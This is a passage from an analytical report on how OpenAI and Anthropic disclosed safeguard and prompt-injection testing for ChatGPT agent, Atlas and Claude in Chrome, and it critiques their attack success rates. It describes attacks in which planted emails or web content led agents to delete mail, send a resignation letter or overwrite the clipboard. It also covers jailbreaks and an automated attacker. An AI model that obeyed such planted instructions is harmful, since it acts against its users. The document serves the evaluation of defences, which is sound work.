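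FAR.AI had 80 hours and got similar results. According to the GPT-5 card, FAR.AI found a possible way around the monitoring, but using it badly reduced the quality of the answers. It found no jailbreak that gave high-quality answers and evaded all the layers. But FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), reported that its team had fully bypassed all real-time safeguards and that OpenAI had dealt with the vulnerability before release. Both accounts may be right, because a complete bypass can still produce poor answers, and "real-time safeguards" leaves out later bans. FAR.AI also found the safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

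In September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) disclosed much of what the July card had left out. UK AISI had started testing in May and continued through both launches, meeting OpenAI's teams about once a week. It had access to helpful-only models and prototype safeguards, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. OpenAI also disabled account bans for the testers. This sensibly let them keep working, but it makes their attacks weak evidence of how far a real attacker would get before being banned.

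UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the whole period. This total isn't comparable with the seven attacks in July, because it also covers GPT-5 and not every vulnerability is a universal attack. Some of the problems were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. Testing the model and monitor on a fixed list of prompts would probably have missed these, which is a strong argument for testing the whole product.

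OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI argued that these flags would eventually get a real attacker banned. This supports the July conclusion better than anything in the July card, since it addresses both how hard the attacks were to find and what would happen to someone who tried. But OpenAI published it two months after launch and gave no figures for hours or flags. On the same day, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the collaboration and the non-public access, and referred readers to OpenAI's post for the details.

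OpenAI also mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing across three safeguard campaigns and referred readers to the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cards for more information. The published hours fall far short of that total. For one GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI reported about 380 hours of work and 46 potential jailbreaks, or roughly one report for every eight hours. If it had published both figures for the 16 specialists in July, readers could have judged how much work each submission took.

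UK AISI reported in December that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a biological jailbreak for one unnamed model, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one for another model, released six months later, took over seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer. Outsiders can't tell whether either model was OpenAI's, but the results fit the July card's more modest claim that jailbreaks exist and are hard to find.

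### How outsiders read the card

The day after the launch, VentureBeat conflated two groups of testers when it reported that OpenAI had given "16 PhD security researchers" 40 hours to test the agent. The 16 people were biosafety specialists, and FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing. VentureBeat also credited the 16 researchers with the seven universal attacks, though later in the article it correctly attributed them to UK AISI. It said the 110 submissions ranged from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information, but they all came from the biological campaign. It also presented a 95% score on a prompt injection test as proof that red teaming had worked.

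VentureBeat made these mistakes, but they were easy to make because OpenAI reported effort in a different unit for each campaign and spread the results over several sections of the card. A table with one row per campaign would have prevented most of the confusion.

Under third-party testing, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists only SecureBio, which measured what the model could do. It leaves out FAR.AI and UK AISI, which broke the model's safeguards.

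Biosecurity specialist Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for taking precautions before it had proof of danger, and she also praised the detail of the system card and the extensive external red teaming. She wrote her article, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. She also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch people who attempted them, and thought the real test would come in the following months. Zvi Mowshowitz was also positive in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, but found it hard to verify how effective OpenAI's efforts were.

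AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gave a more detailed verdict, comparing four companies after GPT-5 came out. It judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and "decent evidence" that their safeguards against biological misuse were fairly robust, but not a full, valid safety case. Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed much less. The post was harsher about security, judging that OpenAI had published nothing of substance on it. The framework requires strong security for a High model as well as safeguards against misuse, because anyone who stole the model could run it without monitors. OpenAI's card has two short paragraphs on security and no test results.

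## July to December 2025: prompt injection testing of ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent named two subjects for human red teaming, biological risk and prompt injection. It described the biological testing over several pages, with the numbers of testers and submissions and some of the hours spent. It described the human testing for prompt injection in four sentences. That emphasis makes sense if risks are ranked by severity, since a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. But most customers would never handle a pathogen, and nearly all of them would send the agent to web pages written by strangers.

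### What OpenAI disclosed about the testers

OpenAI wrote that "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing" attacked the agent at the same time as its own staff, and that the work focused on attacks that could steal data. It did not name the organisations or say how many people took part, how long they spent, which surfaces they attacked, how many problems they found or how many of those it fixed. The findings informed its safeguards throughout development, so the testers probably saw several versions of the agent, but readers can't tell whether anyone attacked the final one.

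OpenAI withheld attack details and fixes to avoid helping attackers, but that reason doesn't justify withholding the number of hours spent testing. It published this kind of information about FAR.AI's biological testing in the same system card, even though it considered the biological threat much more serious. A list of the surfaces tested would have been more sensitive because it could hint at which ones nobody had tried.

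### The model's scores

OpenAI published four scores for how often the model resisted planted instructions. It also ran both versions of Operator through three of the tests. Those results are a much fairer comparison for the new scores than Operator's earlier failure rates of 23% and 20%, which came from a different test.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
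| Text browser, synthetic attacks | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Visual browser, irrelevant instructions found in red teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Visual browser, theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Visual browser, theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The 99.5% came from synthetic attacks on a browser that reads pages as text, where 0.5% of attacks succeeded. In the visual browser, attacks based on red teaming succeeded 5% of the time. Both the browser and the source of the attacks changed between the two tests, so it is unclear which raised the success rate. The pattern fits CAISI's earlier experience with Claude, in which attacks developed for the model did far better than existing ones.

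The theft results were much worse. When the data was already in the conversation, such as an address the user had typed, 22% of attacks succeeded. When the agent had to retrieve the data, for example by opening a mailbox to look for a password-reset code, 33% did. The retrieval test is the closest of the four to what a real thief would attempt. It is also where the new agent fell furthest behind the o3 version of Operator, against which 25% of these attacks succeeded. OpenAI didn't comment on the decline.

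OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, so readers cannot rule out that the decline is noise. If each model had faced its own random sample, a gap between 67% and 75% would have needed about 250 cases per model to be statistically significant by the usual test. OpenAI's original test for Operator had 31 cases. OpenAI probably ran all the models on the same cases, and then a smaller number might have been enough.

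OpenAI labelled all four scores as model-only. The success rate for theft from the full product was presumably below 33%, but outsiders can't tell how far below because the card has no prompt injection score for the full product. OpenAI had published the recall of Operator's monitor, but for ChatGPT agent it disclosed only that it had several monitors and filters and could update them quickly.

The card ends by claiming that OpenAI had created its "strongest suite yet of end-to-end safety protections". This may well be true, especially for biology, but for prompt injection it goes beyond the published evidence. That evidence doesn't cover the protections end to end, and it shows the new model slightly behind o3 Operator on both kinds of theft.

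### Surfaces and safeguards without a score

Hostile text could reach ChatGPT agent through its text browser, its visual browser, its connectors or a file it opened in the terminal. OpenAI published separate rates only for the two browsers. The browser tests may have included a logged-in mailbox as the target, but an email that arrives through a connector doesn't go through the browser, so a monitor that checks the screen, as Operator's did, might have nothing to check.

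User confirmations were another important protection. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, about the same as Operator, though OpenAI thought flaws in the test made the 91% figure too low. For the most serious actions, the agent asked every time before completing a payment or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

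OpenAI reported these results as tests of the agent's own mistakes and did not disclose whether any of the tasks contained hostile text. This omission matters because an attacker can write instructions designed to avoid the confirmation, such as by falsely claiming that the user has already approved the action.

The two small manual tests add very little. In one, OpenAI gave the agent eight tasks in which it might share private data by mistake. In the other, the agent had to refuse ten requests to use sensitive personal data to make decisions about matters like housing, jobs or credit. The agent passed every trial, but with so few trials, the results can't rule out failure rates of 31% and 26%, respectively. OpenAI did not describe an attacker in either test, so many more trials without a failure would still provide little evidence about prompt injection.

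One of the larger misuse tests may be more relevant. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, while o3 Operator had refused 98%. OpenAI was testing whether the agent would carry out harmful or forbidden requests from users, but refusing transfers also helps protect users when the request comes from a hostile web page.

### The restrictions at launch

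OpenAI also restricted what the agent could do at launch to limit the damage from a successful attack. It turned off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, to keep attackers from stealing those facts. It let the terminal fetch only images, certain datasets and associated information. It also kept Operator's watch mode for sensitive sites. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these restrictions.

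The terminal rule may be weaker than it sounds, because a request that only fetches a file can still carry stolen data in its web address, which is how ShadowLeak worked. The protection therefore depended on which servers the terminal could contact. OpenAI gave official government datasets as an example of what it could reach, but published neither a full list nor a test of the rule.

It's difficult to trace what happened to these restrictions. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT agent have only two entries, one for the launch and one for its extension to Enterprise and Edu customers in August. Neither mentions new testing or a change to memory, the terminal or watch mode. But these notes are incomplete. The general ChatGPT release notes show that on 13 October OpenAI made a Slack connector available in agent mode, which gave the agent access to workplace channels and direct messages. That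 entry doesn't mention safety tests.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent and replaced it with ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's help page for the old agent, updated in 2026, still lists watch mode among the safeguards and refers readers to the July 2025 card for information about prompt injection.

### What CAISI found in the released agent

The July card mentions CAISI only in connection with biological testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had also tested the agent's security. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

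CAISI's staff initially thought the traditional software vulnerabilities they had found were useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack. The combination got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and worked about half the time, though OpenAI did not report the number of attempts. CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

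This is a full-stack result, which the card lacks, and it shows a gap in the testing before launch. OpenAI's staff and several security organisations had already attacked the agent, and CAISI had studied it, but they either did not find the flaws in time or did not realise that they mattered.

The earlier testers may have been careful and still missed the flaw. Someone who only writes hostile prompts is unlikely to find a flaw in the surrounding software, while a conventional security tester might find one and dismiss it as harmless, as CAISI nearly did. The number of hours matters less if all the testers have the same skills. A system card that described the testers' backgrounds would help readers judge how varied those skills were.

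OpenAI dated the collaboration to July and released the agent on July 17, so the flaws may have been live for only a week or two. The public learned of them eight weeks after launch. The US government confirmed the work in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The most detailed account of the attack therefore comes from OpenAI, whose product CAISI broke into. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the announcement suggested OpenAI might be exploring a separate red-teaming process for agents.

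Other outsiders waited longer for repairs. Aurascape, a company that sells security controls for AI tools, reported a different vulnerability in agent mode on 4 August. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. OpenAI took six or seven weeks to fix the ShadowLeak vulnerability in deep research. CAISI's direct contact with OpenAI's engineers probably helped, although some flaws are harder to fix than others.

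### Atlas and the July card

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser for Mac with ChatGPT built in. Subscribers on some paid plans could turn on an agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicked and typed in their own browser. Atlas appears to have no system card of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card, which the company had published three months earlier for a product with a different configuration.

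| Feature | ChatGPT agent at launch | Agent mode in Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Remote browser | The user's own browser, including logged-in sites |
| Memory | Off | No access to ChatGPT memories at launch; "browser memories" available if the user enables them, according to a later help page |
| Code | Terminal with limited network access | Cannot run code in the browser |
| Watch mode | Sensitive contexts, such as a logged-in email or bank account | "Specific sensitive sites", such as those of financial institutions |

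Some of the changes made Atlas safer. The agent couldn't download files, install extensions or open other apps. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, it also couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data. Users could run it in a logged-out mode, in which it had no access to their accounts unless they approved it. But in logged-in mode, the agent could start with access to any site where the user was already logged in, so an attacker might be able to steal far more.

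The change to memory is harder to interpret. OpenAI explains in *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* that agent mode can use browser memories, which are details ChatGPT keeps from the sites a person visits, to learn about those sites. This may have been possible from the start, if OpenAI didn't count browser memories as "ChatGPT memories", or OpenAI may have relaxed the rule later. Either way, the agent could now use a kind of stored personal information that OpenAI had kept from it in July to guard against theft. OpenAI published no test of how well the agent protected that information.

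### What "thousands of hours" covered

In the Atlas launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had done "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming" and said the ChatGPT agent card outlined this work. The card contains no such figure. Apart from the quizzes in the novice study, the testing hours in the card add up to fewer than 90, all for biology. OpenAI gave no hours for prompt injection testing.

The "thousands of hours" may have included work OpenAI had not described. In September the company had mentioned more than 5,000 hours of testing for its biological safeguards, and a reader in October could reasonably have wondered whether those were included. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), published in November, partly settled the question by claiming thousands of hours "focused specifically on prompt injection" by internal and external teams.

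The hours represent a serious amount of work if most of them went into agents like Atlas, but OpenAI did not tie them to a product, a version or a period, and some could go back to Operator or earlier. Two thousand hours is roughly one person's working year, so the figure could describe a few people working for a year or a large team working for a month. OpenAI also attached no findings to the figure. It shows that OpenAI took prompt injection seriously, which few people doubted, but hardly anything about how often an attack on Atlas would succeed.

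OpenAI was more careful in its conclusion about the safeguards in Atlas, warning that they would not stop every attack and advising users to limit what they gave the agent and monitor its work. This warning is consistent with everything known about the product, but it is so vague that almost no result could have contradicted it.

### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

The day after the launch, Willison (2025) wrote in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that his biggest complaint was the lack of detail about prompt injection. He felt that OpenAI had mostly relied on the July card to cover it.

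Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had just posted a reply to such concerns, which Willison quoted. Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had done extensive red teaming for this launch, trained the model in new ways to ignore hostile instructions and added systems to detect attacks. He also wrote that prompt injection was an unsolved problem and that attackers would spend a lot of time and money on it. His post is better evidence than the launch post that someone had red-teamed Atlas itself, but neither post reports results.

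Willison found parts of the reply persuasive. He liked logged-out mode and thought OpenAI had an advantage because it could watch for new attacks across all its users. For logged-in mode, Stuckey recommended narrow tasks on very trusted sites, but Willison thought it was unfair to make ordinary people decide which sites and tasks were safe.

He also tried watch mode, which was supposed to pause Atlas on sensitive sites if he looked away. Atlas carried on when he switched to another application, both on the code-hosting site GitHub and on a banking site. One person's quick trial can't show how often watch mode failed, and his bank may not have been on OpenAI's list. But if the list left out some banks, users had no obvious way to know which ones. OpenAI published no figures on how many sensitive sites triggered the pause.

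Other people found problems within days. Fortune (2025) reported in October that one user had hidden "copy to clipboard" commands in the buttons of a web page. When the agent clicked a button, the hidden command could replace what was on the clipboard with a malicious link. The person using the agent might later paste the link and land on a site that stole passwords. OpenAI responded to Fortune's questions by pointing to Stuckey's comments.

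On 28 October, a week after the launch, OpenAI gave agent tasks a separate clipboard. The release notes do not mention the demonstration, but the change seems to block it. Such a quick fix suggests that testing before launch either missed the clipboard problem or found it and treated it as too minor to fix. The July card could not have covered the clipboard in Atlas, because the earlier agent worked in a remote browser.

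Analysts at the research firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers, according to ITPro. OpenAI wrote in November that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection on a significant scale. That is relevant to someone deciding whether to use Atlas that month, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked.

### The automated attacker of December 2025

OpenAI published its most informative account of testing Atlas two months after the launch. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI model that OpenAI had trained to attack the browser agent. This was an early version of an approach that OpenAI later pursued with a model called GPT-Red.

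The attacker writes a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the injection and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, so it learned from its successful and failed attacks. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

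In OpenAI's example, an attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI's description of the example doesn't mention a confirmation request. In July, OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages, and a resignation letter is surely one of those. The attack may have suppressed the confirmation, or OpenAI may have run the example without that safeguard or left the confirmation out of its description. The answer matters to users because OpenAI advised them at the end of the same post to check confirmation requests carefully.

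OpenAI wrote that the attacker had found strategies that appeared neither in its human red teaming nor in reports from outsiders. Some of the attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and a person would take a long time to develop attacks like these. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and gave the update to all Atlas users.

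OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a failure that nobody outside the company had found. But it did not report how many attacks the system discovered, or how often they worked before and after the update. A fair measure of the success rate after the update would need attacks from people or models that played no part in the training.

Without such figures, OpenAI's claim that this process can "materially reduce real-world risk" is plausible but unmeasured. A long list of discoveries could mean either that the attacker was excellent or that the agent was weak. The attacker also had access to private reasoning, so it may have found some attacks that outsiders never would have. Fortune (2025), reporting on the December post, quoted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

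The Atlas release notes do not mention the retrained agent, so they may omit other changes too. They record that in February 2026 OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. A stranger could plant instructions in any of those emails, but the notes include no new prompt injection results. OpenAI later decided to discontinue Atlas and told departing users in a guide that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026.

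## August 2025 to late 2026: Anthropic's attack success rates for browser and computer use

In August 2025, two months before OpenAI released Atlas, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced a browser extension that let Claude view web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser. Anthropic published an attack success rate with the announcement. The rate Anthropic reported for browser attacks later fell from 11.2% to less than 0.08%. Better defences explain some of that fall, but Anthropic also changed the attacks, the number of attempts and the way it counted successes.

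### The pilot of August 2025

Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without its new mitigations, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email imitating a message from the user's employer told Claude to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. The mitigations stopped this attack and cut the overall success rate to 11.2%.

Anthropic ran all the tests in autonomous mode, an experimental setting in which Claude works mostly without asking for approval. By default, the extension asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Testing in autonomous mode was sensible because it measured how often attacks succeed without a user watching. The 11.2% attack success rate is probably too high for a careful user on the default settings, but Anthropic published no test of the approval requests, so it's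 unclear by how much.

The 11.2% corresponds to about 14 of the 123 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 18%. The uncertainty is larger than this interval suggests because many cases shared a scenario. Anthropic also tried four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in a tab's title. The mitigations reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the number of cases, but the smallest number that could produce 35.7% is 14 (5 of 14). With 14 cases, a result of 0% would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 19%.

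The post doesn't identify the testers or give their hours, and it doesn't say how many attempts each case allowed.

Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan and asked for participants whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked financial sites and advised against using the extension on legal or medical ones. It acknowledged that internal tests could not reproduce the full complexity of real browsing, and it wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Anthropic knew that one attack in nine still worked, so it had good reason to keep the release small, and it did not claim that the extension was safe. As with Operator, though, the small release did little to protect the participants, who were using their own browsers.

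Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He said Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen and noted that the default settings kept users more involved. But he objected to leaving security decisions to ordinary users, as he later did with Atlas, and found it hard to imagine that such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

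### About 1% in November 2025

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. In a post on its prompt injection defences, Anthropic gave the new success rate as 1% in the text and 1.4% in a chart. The attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work, and it made 100 attempts in each test environment. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic added that it counted only attacks the model had encountered and used another Claude model to grade the results. This grader sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but hardly ever missed a successful one.

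The 11.2% and 1.4% rates came from different tests, so their ratio means little. Anthropic's chart allows a fairer comparison on the November test, where attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the older Claude Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. The new safeguards account for most of that improvement, because attacks still succeeded 7.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the old ones.

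The 1.4% is a share of attempts, and Anthropic did not publish the share of environments in which at least one attempt worked. Each figure in the chart is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successful attacks. They might all have come from one badly defended environment. If instead every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 100 attempts per environment would have succeeded at least once in about three-quarters of the environments. The published rate is compatible with both situations, which are very different for a user.

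Anthropic also wrote in the post that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. A success rate measured using an automated attacker with known techniques is therefore a poor guide to what skilled people could do. Anthropic called 1% a "meaningful risk" and said it had not solved the problem. On 18 December it opened the beta to subscribers on every paid plan, according to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.

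### What "less than 0.08%" refers to

Anthropic's user help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% for the current configuration, in a passage about Claude Opus 4.8. The page does not give the number of attempts allowed, the number of scenarios or the source of the figure. Two of Anthropic's system cards include a rate of 0.08%, each for a different test.

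In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported giving an automated attacker 10 attempts in each of 389 browser scenarios. With updated safeguards, 0.08% of attempts succeeded, which works out to three successes, each in a different scenario. The previous safeguards had let through only one, but the updated ones raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. A difference of two attacks in 3,890 attempts could easily be chance, so the trade looks good.

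The other is the July 2026 card for Opus 5, which also gave a new score for Opus 4.8. Here the attacks came from professional red teamers, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded. Auto mode provided the safeguards. Its probes, small detectors that use the model's internal workings, flag hostile text before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier checks each action before it runs.

The help page's mention of Opus 4.8 fits the July test, but its description of "known effective attack techniques" fits the automated attacker better. The difference matters to users because, if the 0.08% comes from the July test, it applies only with auto mode on. In May, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 on the red teamers' attacks with the safeguards it deployed at the time.

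| Published | Success rate with safeguards | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot | 11.2% of attacks | Not described | Not disclosed | First mitigations |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 1.4% of attempts | Program using known techniques | 100 | New instructions and classifier |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 0.08% of attempts | Program, with newer environments | 10 | Updated safeguards |
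| May 2026, Opus 4.8 | 0.5% of attempts | Professional red teamers | 10 | Safeguards then deployed |
| July 2026, Opus 4.8 | 0.08% of attempts | Professional red teamers | 10 | Auto mode |
| July 2026, Opus 5 | 0% of attempts | Professional red teamers | 10 | Auto mode |

### New attacks for the browser

Because the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was near zero on the older browser test, Anthropic had professional red teamers look for new attacks in more complicated web environments, and it selected 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with step-by-step thinking turned on, and at least one attempt worked in 81 scenarios. With safeguards, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, in 5 scenarios.

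The red teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. An attacker who worked on Opus 4.8 directly could therefore succeed more often than either figure suggests. Anthropic kept the scenarios out of the training data for the models it tested, but did not say whether it did the same for the probes. If it didn't, the fall from 31.5% to 0.5% would partly reflect the probes' training on the same attacks. Anthropic also did not disclose how many red teamers took part or how long they worked.

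For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. With no safeguards, attacks worked in 11. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate of attacks like these. Anthropic seems to have reused the May set, since the scores for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are unchanged. If so, nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5. Anthropic gave no browser result for Opus 5 with the probes alone, although that is the protection people get in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, when they turn auto mode off.

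The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, claimed more than Anthropic's card did. The zero attack success rate was for Anthropic's strongest safeguards against one collection of attacks.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported scores for Opus 4.5 against newer attacks from professional red teamers. The model failed 17.6% of the time on its own and 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, a reduction of about 5%. In tests published that November, safeguards had reduced its failure rate by more than 80%, from 8.0% to 1.4%.

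Anthropic had changed the grader and turned on extended thinking, so the two tests differ in more than the attacks. But neither change seems likely to explain a twelvefold increase, especially as Anthropic wrote that the new grading produced fewer false positives. The most likely explanation is that the November safeguards were fitted to the attacks used in November. The extension had reached every paid plan in December with a published rate of about 1%, which greatly understated the success rate of the attacks that skilled people later found.

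By August 2026, automatic approval, in which Claude screens its own actions, had become the default when the extension ran as a Cowork session, so testing without human approval was closer to normal use than it had been during the pilot. The extension also asked for permission to open financial sites, which the pilot had blocked. Anthropic reported that none of the newer attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with all safeguards on, and that 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, one of its more powerful models. Its staff checked the successful attacks by hand and found them only in low-severity scenarios.

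### Two hundred attempts at a desktop

From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic also reported separate results for two kinds of agent besides browser agents: coding agents and agents that operate a desktop through its graphical interface. Both tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gave results for one attempt and for 200, with and without safeguards.

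In the coding tests, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In the desktop tests with extended thinking on, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards lowered those rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

The desktop figures look odd at first. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

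1 − (1 − 0.178)^200

which differs from 100% by about 1 part in 10^17. Every scenario should have fallen, yet about a fifth of them survived.

The number of scenarios helps explain this. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.8 card that the desktop test had 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 of 14, so all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios. If those attempts were independent, the success rate in those three was probably below 1.5% per attempt. The other 11 must have averaged about 23% for the overall rate to be 17.8%. The scenarios therefore varied greatly in difficulty, like the tasks in CAISI's hijacking tests. But the attempts weren't independent, because Shade learns from earlier ones, and 200 variations on an idea that doesn't work test a scenario much less thoroughly than 200 fresh ideas would.

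The 17.8% is probably the share of all attempts that succeeded, rather than the success rate of first attempts. One try at each of 14 scenarios could give 14.3% (2 of 14) or 21.4% (3 of 14), but nothing in between. In July, Anthropic published the same kind of figure and labeled it more clearly as the share of all attempts. An attacker that improves with practice would do worse than this average on its first try and better on its last.

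Fourteen scenarios are also too few for precise results. The 95% interval around 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%, and the interval around 57.1% runs from about 33% to 79%. Attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards, which could be chance. The evidence that the safeguards helped is better for single attempts, where the attack success rate nearly halved.

Anthropic said that real attacks would probably succeed less often than those in its tests, because its attacker was optimised against Claude, the agent could always find the planted text and the scenarios were simple. In the Opus 5 card it added that real attackers rarely know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for an attack on one person but less reassuring for text on a public page, since one hostile page can compromise any agent that reads it, as Anthropic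 pointed out in the same card.

The desktop results also depended heavily on the attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded in 200 attempts, and wrote that the model had "fully saturated" the test. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade. Against the same model, with the same number of attempts and no safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 78.6%. Anthropic handled the change well by saying it had replaced the attacker, running Opus 4.6 against the old one too, and publishing both sets of scores.

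By May 2026, Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a new version against Opus 4.6 and other past models. The new version succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic warned readers not to compare these results with those in earlier cards. It did not publish a new score for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell how that model, which had a 0% attack success rate in the earlier coding test, would have done against the new version.

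### Did safeguards make up for a weaker model?

Opus 4.8 resisted some attacks less well than Opus 4.7. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. All results are with thinking turned on.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 24, then 10 | 23, then 15 | 13, then 4 |
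| Desktop, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 1, then 2 | 7, then 8 | 1, then 1 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 101, then 16 | 81, then 5 | 11, then 0 (auto mode) |

Anthropic wrote that the safeguards gave Opus 4.8 a significant boost, "bringing the system in line with Opus 4.7". That is true for the browser, where Opus 4.8 with safeguards did better, but doubtful for coding and wrong for the desktop. On the desktop, attacks broke 8 of 14 scenarios for Opus 4.8 with safeguards and 2 of 14 for Opus 4.7, and the share of successful attempts was about eight times higher for Opus 4.8. The safeguards barely helped there, and the extra broken scenario came from a single success in 200 attempts. The same card includes all the data needed to check Anthropic's claim, which is more than most developers offer, but its summary alone would mislead readers about computer use.

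Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 mistook harmless content for an attack less often, and that the new balance was better. Making a model more suspicious has drawbacks. The Opus 4.5 card describes two cases in which an early version left information out of its answers, and Anthropic thought its measures against prompt injection were probably the cause. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, an outside review, suggested that Anthropic had removed some of this kind of training to avoid dishonesty, and that this had weakened the model's resistance to attacks. That would fit what Anthropic reported, but it is still a guess.

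Another review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, doubted that the safeguards closed the gap and described them as a patch applied at deployment. The desktop results support this doubt, but the objection is weaker for the browser, because people use that product with the safeguards on. Developers who build their own agents on the model can't assume they have the same protection, because Anthropic turns the probes on by default only in its own agent products, and not in all of those.

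In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most robust Opus model on every surface it tested. The card's tables compared it with Opus 4.8 but left out Opus 4.7. In desktop tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. The rate for Opus 4.7 had been 0.46%, so much of the improvement reversed an increase from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

### The Gray Swan benchmark and the newest models

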